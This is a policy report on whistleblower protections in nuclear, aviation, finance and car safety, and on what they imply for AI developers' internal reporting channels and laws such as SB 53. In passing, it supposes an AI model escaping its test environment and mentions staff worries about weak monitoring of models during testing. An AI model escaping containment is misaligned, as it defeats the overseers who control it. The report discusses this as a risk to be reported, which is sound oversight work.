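- They reported to the company and the NRC in parallel, so managers could not edit the findings first.
- Their work would continue until the company's performance showed that it had corrected the conditions behind the order.

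Northeast Utilities proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved the firm. According to NRC (1999) staff, the Commission, the agency's governing body, agreed in May 1998 that Northeast Utilities had improved enough to restart Unit 3, on condition that Little Harbor stayed. Unit 2 restarted in 1999, but Unit 1 never did. The Commission lifted the order in early 1999, but Little Harbor's audits and the NRC's inspections continued.

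The NRC also fined the company a then-record $2.1 million for its many safety problems, and fined it separately for individual acts of retaliation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, the cost of repairs, with no revenue from the idle reactors, nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities. Like the $3 million that the FAA proposed for Boeing, the fine was small beside the company's other losses, and the shutdown was a far stronger reason to change. The group also reports that investigations by the company, a contractor and the NRC all concluded that the faults had accumulated because workers were afraid to report them.

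### Measuring whether people feel free to speak

Employees who are afraid to raise concerns may also be afraid to tell an auditor. The NRC required Little Harbor, Millstone's overseer, to combine several kinds of evidence: employee surveys, reviews of how the company handled concerns, checks on whether it then fixed the problems, and audits of its investigations of retaliation complaints. Little Harbor discussed progress with the company and the NRC at about a dozen public meetings near the plant between May 1997 and January 1999.

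The final test was whether the company could manage without help. Diaz (1999), one of the commissioners, agreed in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* that it had sustained a safety conscious work environment and an effective concerns programme for seven months "with minimal involvement" from Little Harbor. The test is sensible because good survey results are less convincing while an outsider is watching every case, but seven months is a short time to judge whether people have stopped being afraid.

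The NRC now starts by comparing the number of allegations from people on site at each plant with the median for all operating reactor sites, which was three in 2024. It looks more closely at plants far above the median. The threshold for a site with two reactors is three times the median. Two plants exceeded their thresholds that year, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*: Saint Lucie in Florida, with 20 allegations, and Quad Cities in Illinois, with 11.

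The inspections that followed reached opposite conclusions. At Quad Cities, inspectors heard from 179 people and concluded that the environment for raising concerns was adequate. At Saint Lucie, one team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, who said they felt free to raise concerns, although most hesitated to use the employee concerns programme. Another team interviewed about 75 people in operations and found that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment, and that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own chain of command. Averaging responses across the plant could easily have hidden the problem in operations.

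A high count may mean that staff distrust their managers, that they trust the NRC, or that the plant has more faults. Inspectors can find out which only through interviews, which take time. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that could cut direct inspection hours at a typical plant by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

### Slow cases, few of them proved

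In 2024 the NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, other users of nuclear material and their suppliers, down from 268 in 2023. Many contained more than one concern. Over five years the agency substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material. Companies reported almost half of the suspected deliberate violations in 2024 themselves, perhaps partly because the regulator might find out anyway and can take away their licences.

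Retaliation claims fare much worse. The NRC investigates only if the employee's account suggests that they raised a concern, that the employer acted against them at least partly because of it, and that the people responsible for that action knew of the concern. Only 41% of the reactor claims made in 2024 met this test. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation claims made in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the claims that met the test and had closed, 83% closed because the employee withdrew after the NRC had offered mediation or an investigation. These employees may have settled privately, found other work or given up.

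An investigation can take up to a year. The Labor Department is also slow in practice. Section 211 gives it 90 days to issue an order, but in 2005 Congress let employees take their claims to federal court if they had no final decision after a year, presumably because many were waiting that long. Someone without a salary may not be able to wait for either agency.

Part of the NRC's answer is that it now investigates faster. It closed 62 investigations of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, every one within 12 months, according to its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. It also opened 23 retaliation investigations, up from 11 in 2021. But *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), an analysis by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, notes that the average before the pandemic was 40 a year. The firm also noticed that the annual report no longer gave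 the number of investigations that substantiated wrongdoing. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the faster investigations are also finding more wrongdoing.

Before an investigation begins, the NRC can also offer the employee and the company a neutral mediator. Either side may leave at any time, and the employee can then ask for an investigation. The agency believes a quick settlement does less damage to the work environment than a long inquiry. It says about half of mediated cases have historically settled. In 2024 it made 18 offers, and eight led to mediation. By April 2025, only one case mediated that year had settled, and two were still open.

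Mediation may suit an employee who wants money or a job soon. It is less useful to everyone else at the plant, because once the parties settle, the NRC drops its retaliation investigation and any penalty that might have followed. A company with a bad manager can therefore avoid NRC penalties by settling each complaint as it arises.

The NRC reports mostly internal checks on how it handles allegations. Senior investigators review a sample of their office's closed cases each year, and in 2025 they found no serious fault in the 20 they reviewed. The agency also took part in reviews of 13 states that regulate nuclear materials on its behalf. The reviewers read 85 of the states' 182 allegation files and judged the responses prompt and appropriate. Neither group of reviewers asked the people who had made the allegations whether they would do so again.

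### AI without a licence

AI companies in the United States do not need a comparable licence to train or release a model, so no agency could delay a release because the company's safety testers were afraid to raise concerns. Several other kinds of leverage might partly substitute for a licence.

The government could use its contracts to require an AI company to run an employee concerns programme and admit an outside auditor. The contracting agency could refuse to renew if the auditor found that safety staff were afraid to raise concerns. Federal law already protects contractors' staff who report certain dangers. But a company with a large commercial business could give up the contract, and an agency that depended on the company's model might not want to enforce the terms.

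A regulator could also impose an overseer after a company breaks the law. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements with technology companies, including Facebook, have similarly required regular assessments by outsiders. This approach would work even if the company didn't need a licence, but because it requires a violation, the order would probably come after the damage.

Insurers and large customers could demand an audit of the internal channel without a new law. They have money at stake, but many also want the next model soon, and they have no duty to publish what they learn.

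The closest substitute would be a statute that lets an agency or a court delay a release until the company has dealt with its staff's concerns. The Millstone case suggests that a delay would influence a company more than a fine would. AI companies would also resist this power more than any other, and a mistaken order could cost them a lot. Congress could limit the power to cases where an independent overseer has found that the people testing a particular model are afraid to report results.

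An AI company could set up a similar overseer now by hiring a firm with no previous ties to its safety work. The firm would interview each team separately and report to management and the board's independent directors at the same time. Unlike Northeast Utilities, however, the company could dismiss the firm if it disliked the findings. A public commitment to publish the reasons for any dismissal would make this harder, but the company could withdraw that commitment.

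Two details would need to change for AI companies. The NRC does not publish allegation figures for most small employers, because colleagues or managers might work out who had complained. An overseer of small AI safety teams might likewise have to combine their results, which would lose some of the detail that exposed the problem at Saint Lucie. Timing is a harder problem, because Millstone was shut down while Little Harbor worked there for about a year before the first reactor restarted. An AI company that releases a new model every few months would have launched several in that time, so its overseer would need to interview the testers before each release.

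## Finance and car safety: rewards for tips and bans on silencing clauses

Aviation and nuclear regulators offer people who come forward some protection, but no money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also pays them. Congress created the SEC's reward programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The Senate committee behind it recognised that whistleblowers risked "career suicide" and wanted ample rewards, according to *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026).

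### How a tip becomes an award

Under the SEC's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, a whistleblower must be an individual, not a company, but need not work for the business they report. The violation of securities law may be past, ongoing or about to occur. To earn an award, the whistleblower must volunteer information from their own knowledge or analysis before an investigator asks about the subject. When the SEC (2011) adopted the rules, it restricted awards for lawyers, outside accountants and compliance staff, who often learn of misconduct because a company has asked them to look into it.

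A whistleblower can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer, who gives the SEC their own name and contact details instead of the whistleblower's. The whistleblower must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays an award, according to FindLaw's *Confidentiality of submissions*, but the employer never has to learn it.

If the resulting case brings monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays 10 to 30% of all the money it collects, including the first $1 million. Multiple whistleblowers share this amount. A $20 million penalty, collected in full, would yield $2 million to $6 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one person whose information saved SEC staff a lot of time but who received no payment because the SEC had not collected anything from the wrongdoer.

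The SEC pays a higher percentage for important information, for help during the investigation and for using the company's internal channel. It pays a lower percentage to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. When the maximum award would probably not exceed $5 million, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30%. As a result, a $16 million penalty would normally yield an award of $4.8 million, while a $20 million penalty might yield only $2 million.

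The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that, excluding those two people's tips, the total rose to about 15,000 from about 11,000 in each of the two previous years. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC paid more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275, so only about one claimant in seven succeeded.

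Awards recovered somewhat in fiscal year 2026. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million. The average award was about $2.4 million, roughly double the previous year's but less than half the 2024 figure. In 2023 the total was about $600 million, including a single award of $279 million. Annual totals depend heavily on a few recipients. Wang found that by August 2026, three whistleblowers had received nearly 90% of the year's money, while 14 others had received less than $500,000 each.

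Future awards will depend on how much the SEC collects in penalties. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal year 2026, down from a record $8.2 billion two years earlier, more than half of which came from one cryptocurrency case.

### Contracts that keep people from the SEC

A reward is of little use to someone who thinks a contract forbids them to report. Under SEC Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*), no person "may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The main exception protects communications between lawyers and clients.

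The SEC can punish a company for the wording of a contract alone. In 2015, in its first case under its rule against silencing whistleblowers, it fined the contractor KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no employee the statement had stopped from reporting.

The case most relevant to AI start-ups concerned Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. Its separation agreements stated that they did not limit the right to file a claim with a government agency, as the law firm alert *Think Because You Are a Private Company* describes, but they required employees to give up any money that resulted. The SEC (2023) decided that this waiver impeded whistleblowing and fined Monolith $225,000. Monolith neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it told former employees that they could still collect awards. According to Whistleblower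 Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*, 22 people had signed, so the fine came to about $10,000 per agreement.

The rule also covers people who never worked for the company. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million for asking clients who received settlements to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency themselves, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

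The law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC has placed less emphasis on enforcing the rule under the current administration. Some lawyers also doubt that the SEC had the authority to adopt it, and the National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) covers that dispute. The rule is still in force, however, and a later administration could enforce it more strictly.

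### Two laws against retaliation

Employees in finance who are fired for whistleblowing can seek reinstatement under two federal laws, but not under Rule 21F-17. The laws differ in whom they protect and in where the employee must report.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Listed companies, their subsidiaries and many of their contractors | Listed and private companies |
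| Where the employee must report | To a manager, a federal agency or Congress | To the SEC, in writing |
| How to claim | Complain to the Labor Department within 180 days | Sue in federal court, usually within six years |
| Lost wages | Back pay with interest | Double back pay with interest |

For several years it was unclear whether Dodd-Frank also protected people who reported only inside their company. When the SEC adopted its rules, Cooley's *Final Whistleblower Rules* warned that the law presumably did not. The Supreme Court agreed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). A property company had dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but before he had told the SEC. The justices ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers had also missed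 the deadline for a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before they tell their manager, or at the same time. Crowell's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributed part of that year's record number of tips to the ruling. Companies had wanted a narrow reading of the law, but they may have missed some early warnings because of it.

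The second case, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), concerned what a whistleblower must prove under Sarbanes-Oxley. Trevor Murray, who wrote research for UBS customers, told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew it. UBS then fired him, saying it was cutting costs. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the contributing-factor test does not require an employee to prove the employer's ill will.

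This matters because managers rarely write down that they want to punish someone. They may sincerely believe that an employee who keeps raising concerns is difficult to work with. Murray still had not secured his money a year later, when the appeals court set the verdict aside again, this time because the judge had described the test to the jury too loosely.

### The engineer who reported Hyundai

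Car safety shows how a reward can work when the danger is physical. Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act in 2015, after scandals over faulty General Motors ignition switches and Takata airbags. The act lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, pay employees and contractors of car makers, parts suppliers and dealers for reporting a defect or violation likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. As at the SEC, the award is 10 to 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million.

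In August 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, flew to Washington to tell NHTSA that the company was not dealing properly with engines that could seize or catch fire. Hyundai fired him that autumn and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled NHTSA's claims that they had recalled 1.6 million vehicles too late and given the agency inaccurate information. Of the nominal $210 million in penalties, the companies had to pay $81 million in cash. The rest was safety spending and deferred penalties, which NHTSA would collect only if the companies broke the agreement.

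In November 2021, five years after his trip, NHTSA gave Kim the maximum 30% of the cash, more than $24 million. It was the agency's first award. NHTSA did not issue final rules for the programme until December 2024.

Kim could receive an award because American law requires a car maker that finds a dangerous defect to notify NHTSA within five working days and recall the vehicles. Concealing the defect is therefore a violation, even if no rule specifically prohibits the faulty engine design.

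### Does money bring more reports, or better ones?

The best-known evidence on rewards comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, so an employee who exposes fraud there can usually claim a share of the recovered money under the False Claims Act. Healthcare also differs from other industries in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

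*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money. It found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and more of them ended in settlements. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

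Rewards may also deter misconduct. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that the 2010 law exposed to paid whistleblowers for the first time with companies that state reward laws already covered. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. But this estimate relies on statistical signs of fraud, since nobody can count undetected frauds.

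In 2014, Britain's financial regulators told Parliament they had seen no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. The two later studies weaken that conclusion.

A more difficult problem for AI is that rewards may not motivate everyone who could report misconduct. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) gave more than 2,000 employees descriptions of misconduct at work and varied the legal incentives to report it. Money helped when people did not find the misconduct especially offensive. When they already felt a strong moral duty to report it, a reward could be unnecessary or even counterproductive. Many AI safety researchers chose their jobs because they worry about the technology, so they may care more about protection than a reward. People in sales or finance who see a misleading safety claim may respond more to money. However, the employees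 were responding to hypothetical cases, and people might decide differently when their own income is at risk.

Employers mainly object that rewards draw employees away from internal channels, which could fix problems sooner. Debevoise sees this risk in a newer Justice Department programme, which rewards only information the government does not already have. An employee who tells the company first might lose the award if the company then reports itself.

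The SEC designed its rules to reduce this risk. A whistleblower who reports internally has 120 days to send the same information to the SEC (govinfo, 2021). The SEC then treats the information as if it had received it on the date of the internal report, so the whistleblower keeps priority over anyone who reports later. They can also get credit for whatever the company's own investigation finds. In several earlier annual reports, the SEC said that around three-quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had first raised the problem internally or knew that their superiors were already aware of it. These figures exclude whistleblowers who didn't win an award, but they don't suggest that successful ones usually bypass their employers.

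The car safety law goes further by barring NHTSA from paying someone who didn't try to use the manufacturer's internal channel, if that channel protects employees from retaliation. It makes exceptions for people who reasonably expected retaliation or believed that the company already knew. This condition gives companies a reason to build a channel that employees can trust. It might suit AI too, but the wait would need to be much shorter than the SEC's 120 days, because a frontier developer can finish testing a model and release it well within that time.

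### OpenAI's agreements and the SEC

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. According to their letter, which reached Congress and the press, the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and require it to inform staff of their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

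If the letter described the agreements accurately, the waiver was very similar to Monolith's. It would not have mattered that OpenAI was a private company. A fine on the scale of Monolith's would have meant little to OpenAI, but an order to notify former staff could have helped people who still believed they had to stay silent. The SEC can also pay an award for a report about an illegal contract if the sanctions exceed $1 million.

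Besides policing private companies' contracts, the SEC can charge them with fraud if they mislead investors when selling shares. In 2018 it brought such a charge against the blood-testing company Theranos over claims about its technology. An AI company that raised money with invented safety results could face the same charge. An employee who reported the fraud to the SEC in writing could qualify for an award and for Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation, but someone who told only a manager would qualify for neither. The SEC has listed AI among its priorities, although by March 2026 the law firm Debevoise had counted only one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current chairman.

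### What changed at Anthropic

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its American staff gained the protection of the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An engineer who reasonably believes the company is misleading shareholders about a model can now tell a manager and be protected from retaliation, without first contacting the SEC. Under *Murray*, the engineer does not have to prove that a manager meant to retaliate. Anthropic also cannot use an arbitration clause signed in advance to keep such a claim out of court. Staff of other listed companies already had these rights. However, courts have generally not applied the law to people who work abroad, so it may offer little protection to Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

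A listed company must also publish regular reports on its business and risks, which gives employees more official statements to compare with what they see at work. For example, the company might warn investors that its models could one day escape their test environments when one already has. An employee who reported that warning as misleading would have a strong claim to protection if the incident was important enough to matter to investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a similar problem. Alphabet had presented security failures as only a possibility, and the shareholders alleged that it already knew of one.

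But even after an AI company goes public, securities law does not help an employee who reports a danger that the company has described honestly, because the law protects investors rather than the people a dangerous model might harm.

Without a fine, there would be no reward either, however grave the danger or accurate the report, because the reward is 30 per cent of the fine. Raising the percentage or lowering the threshold would not help. Even where there is a fine, the reward may not seem large to AI staff. A $2 million award is less than four years' pay at the median for Anthropic engineers that Ganz and Koch cite, and the whistleblower might wait years for it and share it with a lawyer.

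Legislators could deal with this in two ways. They could require AI companies to report dangerous test results promptly, as car makers must report defects, and set fines for concealment high enough to fund rewards. Or they could pay a fixed sum for useful information, even if no one had broken a rule. The fixed sum would cover more of the dangers that worry AI staff, but officials would have no penalty to help them judge how much a warning was worth.

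## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the reporting channels AI companies built afterwards

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, which was pay they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign the exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked by refusing at nearly $2 million. On May 17 the news site Vox reported the terms, and within about a week OpenAI had dropped them. It told former employees that it would not enforce most of the agreements they had signed, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But people who had signed to protect their shares had good reason to keep quiet, and the public could not know what they might have said. OpenAI dropped the terms more because of the press than because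 of the law, which offered Kokotajlo little protection.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the open letter that complained about confidentiality agreements. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names.

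The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- **No gagging agreements.** A company would not make or enforce an agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- **An anonymous process.** Current and former staff could raise concerns, with verifiable anonymity, with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- **Open criticism.** Staff could also discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
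- **Disclosure as a last resort.** A company would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Companies have the most reason to resist the last principle, because an employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and a mistaken disclosure could not be undone.

### What happens to a safety concern at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, to April 2024, a month before the press reports. The company published its reporting policy that October, three months after whistleblowers complained to the SEC about its agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the reporting channels then ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint.

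The current policy, which OpenAI (2026) issued in January, gives the central role to the Compliance team instead. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. They may report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. The internal procedure depends on whether the report concerns misconduct or AI safety.

Someone who reports misconduct to OpenAI can expect an acknowledgement within two business days. The company checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. In some types of cases, including those involving retaliation, it may check in with the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

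OpenAI has a looser process for AI safety concerns. It prefers staff to raise them in ordinary research and launch discussions, but staff can take a concern to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the matter can end there. Otherwise, Compliance can pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the reporter when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

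An employee who reports expenses fraud therefore gets firmer promises than one who reports that a model could help someone build a weapon. Misconduct includes deliberate breaches of OpenAI's AI safety policies, but not dangerous launches that those policies allow.

The policy could also deter employees from gathering evidence. It lists media leaks as misconduct, along with taking documents outside OpenAI's computer systems "unless protected by law". An employee who wants to show test results to a regulator may need a lawyer to find out whether that exception applies.

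The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, had reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive any frontier company had published, but found that it included no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee and no commitment that employees could enforce in court. AIWI also found that the policy omits some steps that California law now requires, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report.

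### How the other companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies and surveys them about their reporting channels. The comparison below draws on the companies' published policies, the survey answers in Future of Life Institute (2025) and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, much of it relies on the companies' own descriptions of documents that outsiders cannot read.

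| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only for breaches of its safety framework | No, only Google's code of conduct | No, only its code of conduct and harassment policy | No |
| Who may report? | Staff, contractors and other service providers | Staff, board members and apparently research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers and research partners | Current and former staff, contractors and others | Employees |
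| Can they stay anonymous? | Yes | Yes, through an outside platform | Yes | Yes, in a planned process for AI risks | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards |
| Who receives or reviews safety reports? | Compliance, with experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Channels include compliance, legal and HR | In the planned process, a governance team and two AI executives | Managers, legal or HR |
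| Is there a route to the board? | If Compliance escalates the concern | No separate route | Yes | No separate route | None listed |
| Non-disparagement | No such terms, except in some mutual agreements | Gave them up in severance agreements in 2024 | States that agreements do not block safety reports | Has enforced terms against a former executive | No public promise |

Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's and covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework of safeguards for increasingly capable models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. An employee who suspects senior management as a whole would therefore be reporting to one of the people under suspicion. Anthropic promises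 internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, which AIWI describes as a first among frontier companies. For other concerns, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its models and a general forum for staff.

Meta's written rules score fairly well, but the Future of Life Institute considers the company's conduct a reason to distrust them. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a critical book about Meta, the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. Transformer reports that at a public event in November 2025 she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached Facebook. An engineer at Meta could reasonably take the case as a warning, even though her book was not about AI safety.

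According to xAI's own survey answers, its whistleblowing policy covers only violations of law. In July 2025, insiders leaked documents to Business Insider about a project in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its model. The insiders were worried about consent forms that gave xAI "perpetual" rights to the data (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Unless they believed the forms were illegal, they may have had no internal channel that covered their complaint.

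The institute does not grade Microsoft but cites it as one of several large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. None of the AI companies in the table does so. But company-wide totals would show little about whether Microsoft's AI testers feel free to speak.

### How reviewers score the policies

The institute rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 aspects of its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The small differences among the top three mean little. For example, OpenAI received a zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy expressly offers it, and full marks there would bring it roughly level with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI also received full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. It had told the institute that staff could report to a board member, but its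 January policy does not list the board as a place to report concerns.

The criteria on which every company scored zero are more informative. No company showed that it regularly measured how well its channel worked, had an outsider certify the channel, or monitored for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance, which includes risk culture, audit and board oversight. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75% for governance, so stronger commitments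 are possible. The scores cover only written commitments, and companies may do more or less in practice.

### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and whistleblowing scholars, called on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral to publish their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had done so. AIWI's *AI Companies* also asked them to publish results, such as how many reports they received, how many whistleblowers stayed anonymous and how many later left the company.

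AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025. The institute's 2026 index, using evidence up to June 3, found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral still had no public policy.

AIWI argues that publication would do a company almost no harm, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. That seems right for the policy itself, but results from a small safety team would be more sensitive. A company could instead publish totals for its whole staff.

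### Are internal channels enough?

OpenAI's main argument for handling safety concerns internally is that judging them can be "a high context endeavor". A test result may alarm one engineer but not a colleague who knows what safeguards the company will add before launch. The company's experts already know about these plans and could change the model or delay its release the same day.

OpenAI forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, citing the technology's importance to national security. Outsiders can pose a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. But AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also argued that they need to protect trade secrets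 when lobbying against laws that contain whistleblower protections, The Information reported. That argument is much weaker against a law that protects only confidential reports to officials.

Evidence from other industries offers some support for internal channels. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may receive more of them. In either case, fines and lawsuits are a poor measure of dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

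Critics' first objection is that the company investigates complaints against itself. Moving investigations from Legal to Compliance reduces the conflict of interest at OpenAI, but both teams answer to the same company. If an employee complains that executives are launching a model too soon, Compliance has to decide whether to challenge them, and the employee cannot appeal if it doesn't. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those that company lawyers run.

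AIWI supports this warning with research showing that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The share is high partly because most whistleblowers report inside the company first, and an employer can rarely punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The figure therefore doesn't measure an employee's risk of retaliation, but it does show that people who use the official channel can still face it.

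The second objection is that staff censor themselves. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed at frontier companies did not know about or understand their employers' reporting systems. One said that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". According to at least one former insider, managers would automatically learn that an employee had taken training on how to report. AIWI does not give the number of interviews, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried. Still, Boeing's staff and the operators at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant had similar doubts about their companies' channels, so AI companies probably have the same problem.

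Other employees do speak up, but their companies don't always listen. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting the race to build AI ahead of safety, according to an Axios report relayed by The New Voice of Ukraine in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. A better hotline would not settle that disagreement, because managers may already know of the danger and have decided to accept it. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Koch and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that a company left to police itself "shares only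 what it wants and hides the rest".

Internal channels are therefore most useful when managers don't know about a problem and would want to fix it. They are much less useful when the managers are the problem, or when staff are too afraid to report.

Outside reviewers could ease employees' fear of speaking up. Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent firm check whether a company follows its own safety framework, partly by interviewing staff. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management, although they may hold back with reviewers too. Anthropic has committed to commissioning such reviews. But even the most thorough version Homewood and colleagues propose would happen only once a year, too seldom to cover every new model before its release.

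## California's SB 53 and New York's reporting portal

AI companies' own reporting policies gave staff little they could enforce in court. Some staff gained enforceable protections on January 1, 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The act requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and forbids all frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks.

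### From a vetoed bill to a narrower law

California came close to a broader law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after 165 industry opponents warned of regulatory overreach.

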